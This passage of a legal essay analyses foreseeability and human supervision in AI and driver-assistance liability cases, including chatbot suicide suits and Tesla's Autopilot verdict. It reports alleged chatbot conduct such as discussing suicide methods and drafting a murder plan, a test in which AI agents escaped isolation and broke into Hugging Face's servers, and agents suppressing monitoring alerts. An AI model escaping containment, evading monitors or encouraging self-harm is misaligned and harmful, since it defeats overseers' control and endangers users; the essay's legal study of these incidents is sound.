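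Conway found a duty on another basis, the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992). In that case, a power company's employee had marked out where it was safe to dig, and a man working in the marked area hit a live underground cable. The court held that anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" has a duty to reduce the risk or ensure that others take adequate precautions. It called the area of danger a "zone of risk". Following a later Florida case, Conway also required that the defendant be in a position to control the risk.

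She then applied both parts in two sentences. She reasoned that the complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, and that by releasing the app to the public they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. The relevant control was over the product, not the boy. The alleged knowledge helped to show foreseeability, but the rule requires only that a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger, not that the defendant knew of it.

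In this passage, Conway described the danger very generally, as "inherent risks of harm", and didn't ask whether the defendants should have expected suicide in particular. That is consistent with *McCain*, under which courts use a broad description to decide whether a duty exists and examine the particular injury later, when they consider causation. A Florida developer can therefore lose the argument about duty and still tell a jury that the death was too unusual a result of its conduct. Under *McCain*, though, the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the injury came about.

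Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct wasn't aimed at Garcia herself. Conway also dismissed Alphabet, Google's parent company, at Garcia's request. She let almost all the other claims proceed, including one that Google had aided and abetted the developer. That claim requires actual knowledge, not just that Google should have known, but Conway thought the allegations about research inside Google could support it. She let the product liability claims proceed only where they concern defects in the app's design, such as the lack of an age check, and not the ideas its characters expressed.

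Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, reads the order as showing that developers need not foresee the precise sequence of events that leads to a suicide. That reading is right about duty, but Sayidali goes too far in writing that the court concluded the defendants have a duty of care. Conway held only that Garcia had alleged enough to support one. Sayidali adds that Florida's test sets a low threshold and that other states could reach a different result on the same facts.

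The order's reasoning on duty is also thin. It treats the defendants as a group, although Google's ability to control the risk must have differed from that of the company running the app. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided what the defendants knew, and no appeal court reviewed the order. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope about how such cases end, and the settlement doesn't show whether that warning was right.

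### The ChatGPT death cases

OpenAI has raised foreseeability in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed, among other things, his misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the product. It pointed out that its terms require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards or using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

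The terms of use are weak evidence that the use was unforeseeable, because a company rarely forbids something it did not foresee. California's model jury instruction on product misuse also requires the misuse to have been so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a teenager ignoring a website's terms is hardly extraordinary. The terms may help OpenAI more on other points, such as whether it took reasonable care or whether the boy shared the fault. The 100 referrals could help either side, because they suggest that the safeguards often worked but also that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger from the same user.

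No court has tested these allegations at trial. On 3 February, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that twelve suits, including *Raine*, be coordinated in what is now proceeding number 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the estate of a woman whose son had killed her opposed it. Murphy found the suits complex and suitable for joint handling, but he didn't decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty or should have foreseen any of the deaths.

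The claimants who asked for coordination mostly describe the harm broadly. Their memorandum lists design features that they say make people dependent on ChatGPT, such as a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to agree with the user. They call some of these features "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users", but they also call ChatGPT's outputs unpredictable. These claims are compatible because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable.

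The number of ChatGPT users supports the argument that harm was foreseeable. According to the memorandum, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If, hypothetically, one user in a million had a dangerous conversation each week, there would be over 700 such conversations a week. Foreseeability depends on what the company should have expected, and an event that is extremely unlikely for any one user can be nearly certain to happen to someone among all its users. However, the number of users doesn't prove that OpenAI could have identified which conversations were dangerous.

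By 1 December 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, claimants would lose their strict liability claims and have to rely more on negligence, where foreseeability matters more.

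A recent suit in this group resembles *Hughes*. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese civil engineer, alleges that ChatGPT became a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son Mathias after the boy mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. He told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. According to the suit, when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, the chatbot romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. OpenAI's engineers would hardly have predicted that Stoic philosophy would play a part in a teenager's suicide. But if the allegations are true, a familiar danger came about in an unusual way, as it did with the exploding lamp in *Hughes*.

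The federal case *Lyons v. OpenAI* raises the question of whose injury the company had to expect. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had spent months confirming his delusion that she was plotting against him. Her estate has sued separately in California state court, and in March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the two cases were so similar.

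Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to stop the federal case against OpenAI. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that a claim for failure to warn depends on the risk that the defendant knew or should have known about, and that the risk of Soelberg harming himself "may not be the same risk" as that of his harming his mother. A court could therefore find one death foreseeable and not the other, even though the same ChatGPT conversations preceded both. Seeborg was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, not what OpenAI should have foreseen. But his reasoning suggests that "harm to vulnerable users" may be too broad a description of the risk when the victim never used the product.

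### Crimes that users commit

When a user attacks somebody, the developer can also argue that another person chose to commit the crime. A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people, alleges that the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT contributed to the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he would do and that it had no duty to warn anyone.

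American law has traditionally been sympathetic to this kind of argument. Kowert describes a Kentucky case from 1910 in which a railway carelessly spilled petrol into a street. The court held that the railway would be liable if a man had ignited it by carelessly lighting a cigar, but not if he had done so on purpose. In a Massachusetts case from 2002, a parole board released a convicted murderer who later shot a police officer, and the court held that the shooting was too unforeseeable for the state to be liable.

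An exception applies to defendants whose job was to guard against what happened. Kowert quotes Judge Richard Posner's example of a zoo that lets a tiger escape and can't blame the tiger for mauling people. A developer is in the zoo's position only if the law already requires it to protect strangers from dangerous users, and the parties dispute whether it does.

The best-known source of such a duty is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university therapist that he intended to kill a woman whom the therapist could easily have identified, and he later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A Florida appeals court refused to follow this rule in 1991, partly because it thought psychiatrists could not reliably foresee violence. If Florida's judges did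 not expect a psychiatrist to foresee violence by a patient examined in person, OpenAI can reasonably argue that they should not expect it of a company that handles hundreds of millions of users' conversations, most of which no employee reads.

OpenAI's position is weaker if the claim concerns what ChatGPT said. The company could have warned the police only if it had noticed a particular man, and it may not have known about him. But a developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a shooting without knowing who will ask. It only has to expect that somebody will, and developers do expect this, since they train models to refuse many such requests. The claimants would still need to show that the man's questions revealed enough for a well-trained model to detect the danger, because an innocent person might also ask when a building is busiest.

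Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a more direct allegation in another suit, that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it. If that is true, the dangerous purpose was explicit in the conversation, and OpenAI could hardly argue that the request looked innocent.

### The Hugging Face break-in

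In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that OpenAI believed it had isolated from the internet. They escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. In a letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) described an intrusion lasting several days. According to KQED, the developers had told the models to hack but hadn't told them to leave the test or enter another company's servers.

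California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from those practices. Bonta also claims that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety, but all the state's claims are still allegations.

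The three levels of description apply here too. At the narrowest, nobody could have predicted that agents would use this vulnerability to enter this company. At the broadest, everyone knows that AI systems sometimes do things without permission. The middle level is the danger that agents trained and instructed to hack will attack a real system if the test is not fully isolated. That seems the right level, because this danger is presumably why OpenAI tried to isolate the test. The attempt shows that the company had the general danger in mind, but not that it knew the isolation was inadequate.

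OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may help OpenAI argue that its safeguards were as good as anyone else's. But OpenAI also concedes much of the state's case on foreseeability, since a reasonable developer would expect a danger that the whole industry has identified. How much it concedes depends on when the labs identified the danger.

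Timing also weakens some of Bonta's evidence. The complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and November research suggesting that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both came out after the attack, so neither shows by itself what the company should have expected in July. They better support the court order Bonta wants, which is about future harm.

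Public nuisance also differs from negligence. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), California's leading case on lead paint, the state's Court of Appeal upheld liability against companies that had promoted the paint for use in homes when they actually knew it was dangerous. If the court requires the same proof of knowledge from Bonta, he will have to show that OpenAI's managers actually knew of the danger, not just that an attack was foreseeable.

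### Whether expecting the unexpected is enough

Developers know that their models will sometimes behave in ways nobody anticipated. Legal scholars disagree about whether that knowledge makes the resulting harm foreseeable. The answer will matter more as AI agents take on more varied work.

Kowert (2017) responds to the suggestion that a learning system's experiences after sale might make its behaviour so unpredictable that they count as a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the original wrongdoer of liability. Kowert argues that American courts have been abandoning superseding cause as a separate doctrine and increasingly ask whether the harm was an ordinary foreseeable result, then divide the fault by percentage. In one of Kowert's examples, a robot butler learns racism from its owner and attacks a delivery driver. The owner would bear part of the fault, but the developer might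 too.

This argument removes one label for the developer's defence, but a developer can still say that the attack was not among the risks it should have foreseen. Kowert acknowledges that unforeseeability also matters when a court decides whether anyone was careless, because a harm that seems very improbable justifies less spending on prevention. The doctrine may also have declined less than Kowert suggests, since two of the examples in which it protected a defendant date from 2002. Finally, a court can divide fault only if someone else shares it, and when agents break into a company on their own initiative, there may be nobody to share it with the developer.

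Abungu focuses on agents that cause personal injury with little or no human oversight, such as one that switches on a stove while the resident is asleep. Abungu argues that unpredictability comes from "abstraction choices", developers' decisions to favour performance over systems that people can understand and predict, and that it would be unfair for developers to benefit from unpredictability they chose. Abungu would therefore have courts accept, when deciding whether a duty exists, that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Courts would still examine the particular facts when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

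Under Abungu's proposal, foreseeability would exclude almost nothing at the duty stage, because it is hard to think of an injury by an AI agent that doesn't involve misalignment, malfunction or misuse. The American Law Institute's influential *Restatement (Third) of Torts* already recommends leaving foreseeability out of duty and considering it when deciding whether the defendant was careless, so the proposal is less radical than it sounds. It would mainly stop judges from dismissing cases before anyone has seen the evidence.

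The argument about choice is more doubtful. It works best when the developer could have built a more predictable system that did roughly the same job. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose agent from rules that people can read, so the developer's real choice was whether to release the agent, and for what uses. A developer can make that choice carelessly, but a court would have to judge it by the dangers apparent at the time, so the argument still depends on foreseeability.

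Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* comes closest to treating unpredictability itself as something to foresee. Rane argues that ordinary people can't anticipate harmful AI behaviour because it differs from human behaviour in unintuitive ways. Developers could learn a lot about it with enough time and money, but they have the least incentive to do so. Unlike consumers, though, they do know to "expect the unexpected". Rane proposes legal presumptions, including one against using AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut them by publishing its model's behaviour in full, having outsiders test it on realistic uses and releasing data that others can verify.

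Read literally, "expect the unexpected" would make every harm foreseeable. Pharmaceutical companies know that new drugs sometimes have surprising side effects, but negligence law doesn't hold them liable for every one. The presumption against risky uses is also too broad, because it would count against a medical system that makes serious mistakes but fewer of them than doctors do. Rane's proposal is more convincing as an argument about what developers must do to discover risks. Someone who knows that surprises are likely has a reason to look for them, and can't fairly plead ignorance of what a reasonable search would have found.

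On that view, a developer who expects its system to behave in unexpected ways must take general precautions such as testing, monitoring and isolation, and must answer for harms that those precautions should have caught. That expectation alone doesn't make the developer answerable for harms that a reasonable search would have missed. The Hugging Face break-in is a fairly easy case. Isolation exists to contain behaviour that nobody can specify in advance, so the state shouldn't have to show that OpenAI could predict the agents' route. A harmful conversation is a harder case, because an isolated test either has a way out or doesn't, while a chatbot can have unlimited conversations and no company can try them all.

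This approach is vulnerable to hindsight. After an accident, an expert can nearly always design a test that would have revealed the danger, so a court has to consider which tests a sensible developer would have run beforehand. If an app is rated suitable for 12-year-olds, simulating long romantic conversations with a lonely teenager seems an obvious test. Checking what a character says when a boy talks about coming home is much less obvious, unless earlier tests had already shown how attached such a user could become.

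## Human supervision: when the person watching the system is held responsible

A developer that can't foresee everything its system will do can have a person watch it and step in when something goes wrong. If that person misses the problem, the developer can argue that the person was in control. Most rulings on this argument concern cars. Drivers have used software that steers and brakes for about a decade, and cars often record what the driver and the software each did in the seconds before a crash.

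Holding the supervisor responsible is reasonable because someone who can brake, steer or switch off the software can prevent most accidents, whatever the software does. Traffic law already makes drivers responsible for their cars, and a driver who could blame the software would have less reason to watch the road. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Tesla's Autopilot is at Level 2, which means the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must pay attention the whole time and take over whenever necessary.

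People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. After half an hour, they missed noticeably more of them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to do this kind of monitoring and to take over in the hardest moments, with little recent practice. Better software can make the problem worse, because a driver who stays alert when the car makes a mistake every mile starts looking at their phone when it makes one every 10,000 miles. Designers have known this for decades, so they can expect the supervisor to fail some of the time.

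The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, despite having had only limited control over it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a legal counterpart, the "liability sink", which arises because the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. This applies less to serious car accidents in the United States. The driver is easy to sue but rarely has tens of millions of dollars, so the victims' lawyers, unlike prosecutors, have a strong financial reason to pursue the manufacturer as well.

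Jurors may bring their own instincts about blame to a case. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated. But people still assigned some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) raises the worry that drivers may learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the machine gets the blame.

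Elish warns about where blame tends to fall, but her concept doesn't prove that a particular operator was blameless, and some operators behaved very badly.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida. He had Autopilot on and was on the phone to American Airlines to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. On a two-lane country road he dropped the phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

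Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), issued on 26 June, before the trial, sets out most of the evidence. Much of it supports the view that McGee was in control. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, and he was pressing the accelerator to go faster. About a minute before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. He admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He also said he had known it was his job, not the car's, to notice a stop sign.

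Other evidence shows that Tesla did little to keep McGee attentive. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on the road where he crashed. When a driver ignored the car's warnings to pay attention, Autopilot locked them out, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee could end a strikeout by shifting into park and back into drive. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the day of the crash. Tesla recorded his misuse but didn't significantly restrict his access to Autopilot.

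The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not brake or warn McGee about any of them. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was roughly 150 feet away. McGee was looking at the floor, so an alert that late was nearly useless to him.

The victims' side made four claims against Tesla, and Bloom let two of them go to the jury.

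| Claim | Bloom's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Jury to decide | Experts gave enough evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged inattention and contributed to the crash |
| Failure to warn | Jury to decide | The on-screen messages gave instructions without stating the danger, and the manual's warnings may have been too hard to find |
| Manufacturing defect | Dismissed | No evidence showed that McGee's car differed from the design Tesla intended |
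| Negligent misrepresentation | Dismissed | The victims had not relied on anything Tesla said |

The claimants had suggested that mistakes in developing AI might count as manufacturing defects, an idea close to Herbosch's proposal about bad training data. Bloom replied that even though the technology was new, the claimants still had to prove that something had gone wrong in making this car.

Tesla argued that McGee was the only legal cause of the crash. Bloom disagreed, because under Florida law an injury can have several causes as long as each is substantial. McGee had conceded that he was responsible for driving safely. But a driver can have that responsibility and still expect the system to work well, and McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

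The question of warnings, like foreseeability, depended largely on how Judge Bloom described the danger. Tesla said that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she wasn't convinced that this was obvious to an ordinary buyer. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (about 7%) believed that the car could drive itself.

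The claimants' evidence on causation was weaker. Their experts accepted that McGee might have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign. One of them, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. The strikeouts seem to be better evidence than the name, because they showed Tesla that this driver was not supervising the car. A longer lockout would have forced him to steer, although he might still have reached for the phone on the floor.

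### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the claimants. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) puts the total compensatory damages at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla has to pay 33% of that $129 million, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

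The jury could award punitive damages against Tesla while considering it less responsible for the crash, because the percentages divide responsibility for one crash, whereas punitive damages concern how Tesla designed and sold Autopilot to all its customers. In cases about cars, Florida allows them only for a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom let the jury consider them partly because of a recommendation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. After investigating a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla didn't do this, although the claimants had evidence that it could have.

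Findings by the federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), are less useful for showing what Tesla knew in 2019. NHTSA's criticism of Autopilot's "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority" describes the supervision problem very well, but it came years after McGee's crash.

Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that no car in the world would have stopped while its driver was telling it to "go". It also argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so verdicts like this one would discourage manufacturers from adding such features. That concern is fair for safety features in general but less convincing for McGee, because Tesla's own software had identified him as a reckless driver 23 times. Tesla could have locked him out of Autopilot for longer without taking it away from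 anyone else.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. One of the three alleged design defects is that the car did not brake for objects outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed in July with three other business groups, makes a good point that a car that brakes for such objects will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. This matters because Tesla says it should get a new trial if even one of the theories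 put to the jury lacked enough evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) has also filed a brief supporting Tesla.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, because it considered the system state of the art. Bloom said her case differed because it had more evidence of what Tesla knew and could have fixed. The parties also dispute how to apply Florida's cap of three times the compensatory damages. The cap is about $128 million if only Tesla's $42.6 million share counts, but $387 million, well above the award, if the full $129 million counts. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least apply the lower cap. The news site Electrek objects that the lower cap would weaken the financial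 penalty for a company that oversells its driver-assistance software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the appeal, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists it as pending.

Even if the verdict survives, it won't make Tesla liable every time a driver overrides Autopilot. McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20% of the way, and both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed on to some degree. In a later crash in Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In that case, Tesla would have a much stronger argument that the driver, not the software, was controlling the car's speed.

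### Cases in which prosecutors charged only the driver

In criminal cases, the human supervisor has usually been the only defendant. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary, had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

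The NTSB's investigation found failures well beyond the operator's. Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had programmed the car to wait a second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause but listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

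*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) used the case to illustrate Elish's idea, stating that the carmaker, the software developer and the state of Arizona bore no responsibility. This is accurate for the criminal case but too strong if it includes civil liability, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks. Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, and her failure to do so was serious. But Uber designed her job and chose to have one person do it alone for hours.

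Kevin Aziz Riad, an ordinary Tesla owner, was using Autopilot in December 2019 when his car left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people inside. California prosecutors did not charge Tesla, but they charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. It was probably the first American felony case against a driver using a widely sold driver-assistance system. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in June 2023.

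China's Supreme People's Court has taken the strictest position on drivers. In February 2026 it published a guiding case, which lower courts are expected to follow in similar disputes, about a drunk man who switched on his car's assisted driving and went to sleep in the passenger seat. He had fitted a device that made the car register hands on the wheel. The court said that an assisted-driving system does not replace the driver, and that someone who activates it is still driving. The man could not have reached the pedals in time to prevent an accident, but only because he had moved away from them and disabled the check that would have detected his absence from the wheel.

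None of these outcomes means that the driver alone was responsible. A criminal court decides whether the defendant committed an offence, usually one that requires a guilty state of mind or gross carelessness, and it does not divide fault by percentage. Prosecutors can prove fairly easily that one driver was watching television, but it is much harder to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company was criminally careless when the relevant decisions were spread among dozens of engineers and managers. A civil jury in Riad's case could have found him mostly at fault and still made Tesla pay damages, as the jury in Benavides did. The Chinese ruling likewise concerns the driver's guilt and does not rule out a claim that the manufacturer sold a defective car.

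### What a product's name says about who is driving

A company that argues in court that its customers are in control may have given those customers a different impression. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses Tesla to build and sell cars in the state, accused it of misleading advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and its claims about what the features could do. Neither feature made the car autonomous. Tesla pointed out that its website told buyers to supervise them, and argued that the department had known about the names for years without objecting.

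After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found that both names were misleading. "Full Self-Driving Capability" was false because the car could not drive itself, and Tesla had exploited an ambiguity in "Autopilot". The disclaimers did not fix this, because a buyer shouldn't need the small print to learn that a name means the opposite of what it seems to mean. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to correct its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect.

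Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend Tesla's sales licence. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding that it had misled customers.

The department did not have to show that the names had caused a crash or even that any particular buyer had believed them. Those points are a bigger obstacle in private lawsuits. McGee said that Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car. In a separate case brought by buyers, Tesla argues that they cannot sue as a group because nothing shows that all of them saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. But a name can be evidence about supervision, because it affects how closely people think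 they need to watch. If a company's marketing suggests that the car drives itself, jurors may not accept the company's claim that the driver always knew otherwise.

### Vehicles with no driver

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle in advance who is responsible. Under the Act, a car travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can do this safely and legally. A manufacturer therefore cannot call a car self-driving if its safety depends on someone watching the road.

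| Type of vehicle | What the person inside has to do | Who answers for how it drives |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, such as Autopilot | Watch the road constantly | The driver |
| Authorised self-driving car with a "user-in-charge" | Stay fit to drive and take over when the car asks | The authorised company, until the time allowed for taking over has run out |
| Authorised self-driving car without a user-in-charge | Nothing | The authorised company, with a licensed operator responsible for overseeing the journey |

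Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a user-in-charge sits where they could drive but is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. When the car signals them to take over, it must give them enough time to prepare, and it must remain safe if they don't respond. They are still responsible for other things, such as insurance and children's seat belts. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself, so a British dispute over a name like "Full Self-Driving" could end in a criminal court. An injured person would normally claim from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

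This largely prevents the user-in-charge from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it does not protect drivers of cars that fall just short of authorisation. A car that handles 99% of a journey well is likely to make its driver inattentive, and under the Act that driver is still fully responsible for the remaining 1%. The government aims to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to apply its main rules.

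American regulators have reached similar results piece by piece. NHTSA told Google in 2016 that it would treat the self-driving system, rather than a passenger, as the "driver" under some federal safety standards. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a California law has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company responsible for the vehicle.

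Regulators have imposed the strongest penalties by suspending permits. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. There was no supervisor in the car whom Cruise could blame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it considered the cars unsafe and partly because it said the company had withheld information about the dragging.

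Regulators can also demand a correction for every car at once. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 robotaxis in December 2025 after some illegally passed stopped school buses. A ticket might persuade one human driver to be more careful, but Waymo's cars share the same software, so the company can change how thousands of them drive by correcting it.

Robotaxi companies employ people who help the cars remotely when they get stuck. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* includes remote operators among those likely to be blamed for wider failures. A remote worker helping a car at a blocked street may see only what its cameras show, with a delay, and may be unable to brake. Responsibility for the driving should stay with the company unless the worker could realistically have stopped the car.

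### Time, information and means

Together, these cases suggest that courts can decide how much responsibility a human supervisor should bear by asking whether the person had the time, information and means to prevent the harm. No court has adopted this test in those words, but it explains the outcomes better than asking only whether an override existed.

McGee had 11 seconds, a clear view if he had looked up, and a working brake, so it makes sense that the jury considered him mostly responsible. An attentive driver who first learned of the danger from Autopilot's last alert would have had 1.65 seconds to react, and Uber's alert gave Vasquez 0.2 seconds. If the software had suddenly swerved towards the victims that late, neither driver could have done much, however carefully they were watching.

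What a developer should fix also depends on whether operators lack information or the means to act on it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which discusses civilian harm caused by military teams of humans and AI, separates operators who understand the situation but feel unable to affect it from those who don't understand it at all. Better alerts might help operators who don't understand the situation, but would not help those who have no effective way to intervene.

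A court also has to consider why the person lacked something they needed to supervise the system. The drunk driver in China gave up his own means of control, so he can't rely on his lack of it. A company that gives its product a misleading name, or pays one person to watch a road for hours, has made good supervision less likely. A developer can therefore share the blame for a crash that the driver could have prevented, as in Benavides. McGee's strikeouts had been accumulating for three months, so the developer had much longer than 11 seconds to deal with his inattention.

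The same approach applies outside cars. Suppose an employee at the hardware shop must approve each chatbot answer before it is sent. If she checks 20 answers an hour, knows which chemicals are dangerous together and can block an answer, she shares responsibility for letting through the advice about bleach and ammonia. If the shop expects her to approve 600 an hour, she has six seconds for each and will soon approve nearly everything. The shop could tell a court that a human had checked the advice, but under those conditions her approval would be stronger evidence of the shop's fault than of hers.

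## The standard of care: which precautions are enough

If the hardware shop's employee checked 20 answers an hour instead of 600, the shop would need 30 people to do her job. A court would have to decide whether reasonable care requires that many people, or whether a cheaper precaution, such as a filter, would be enough.

The precautions a court considers depend on what it thinks the company can control. Judges who think a developer has little power over individual answers tend to ask for warnings and ordinary efforts to improve accuracy. If they think the developer could have recognised and blocked a particular kind of output, they ask why it didn't. But a developer can always run one more test, so courts also need a way to decide when it has done enough.

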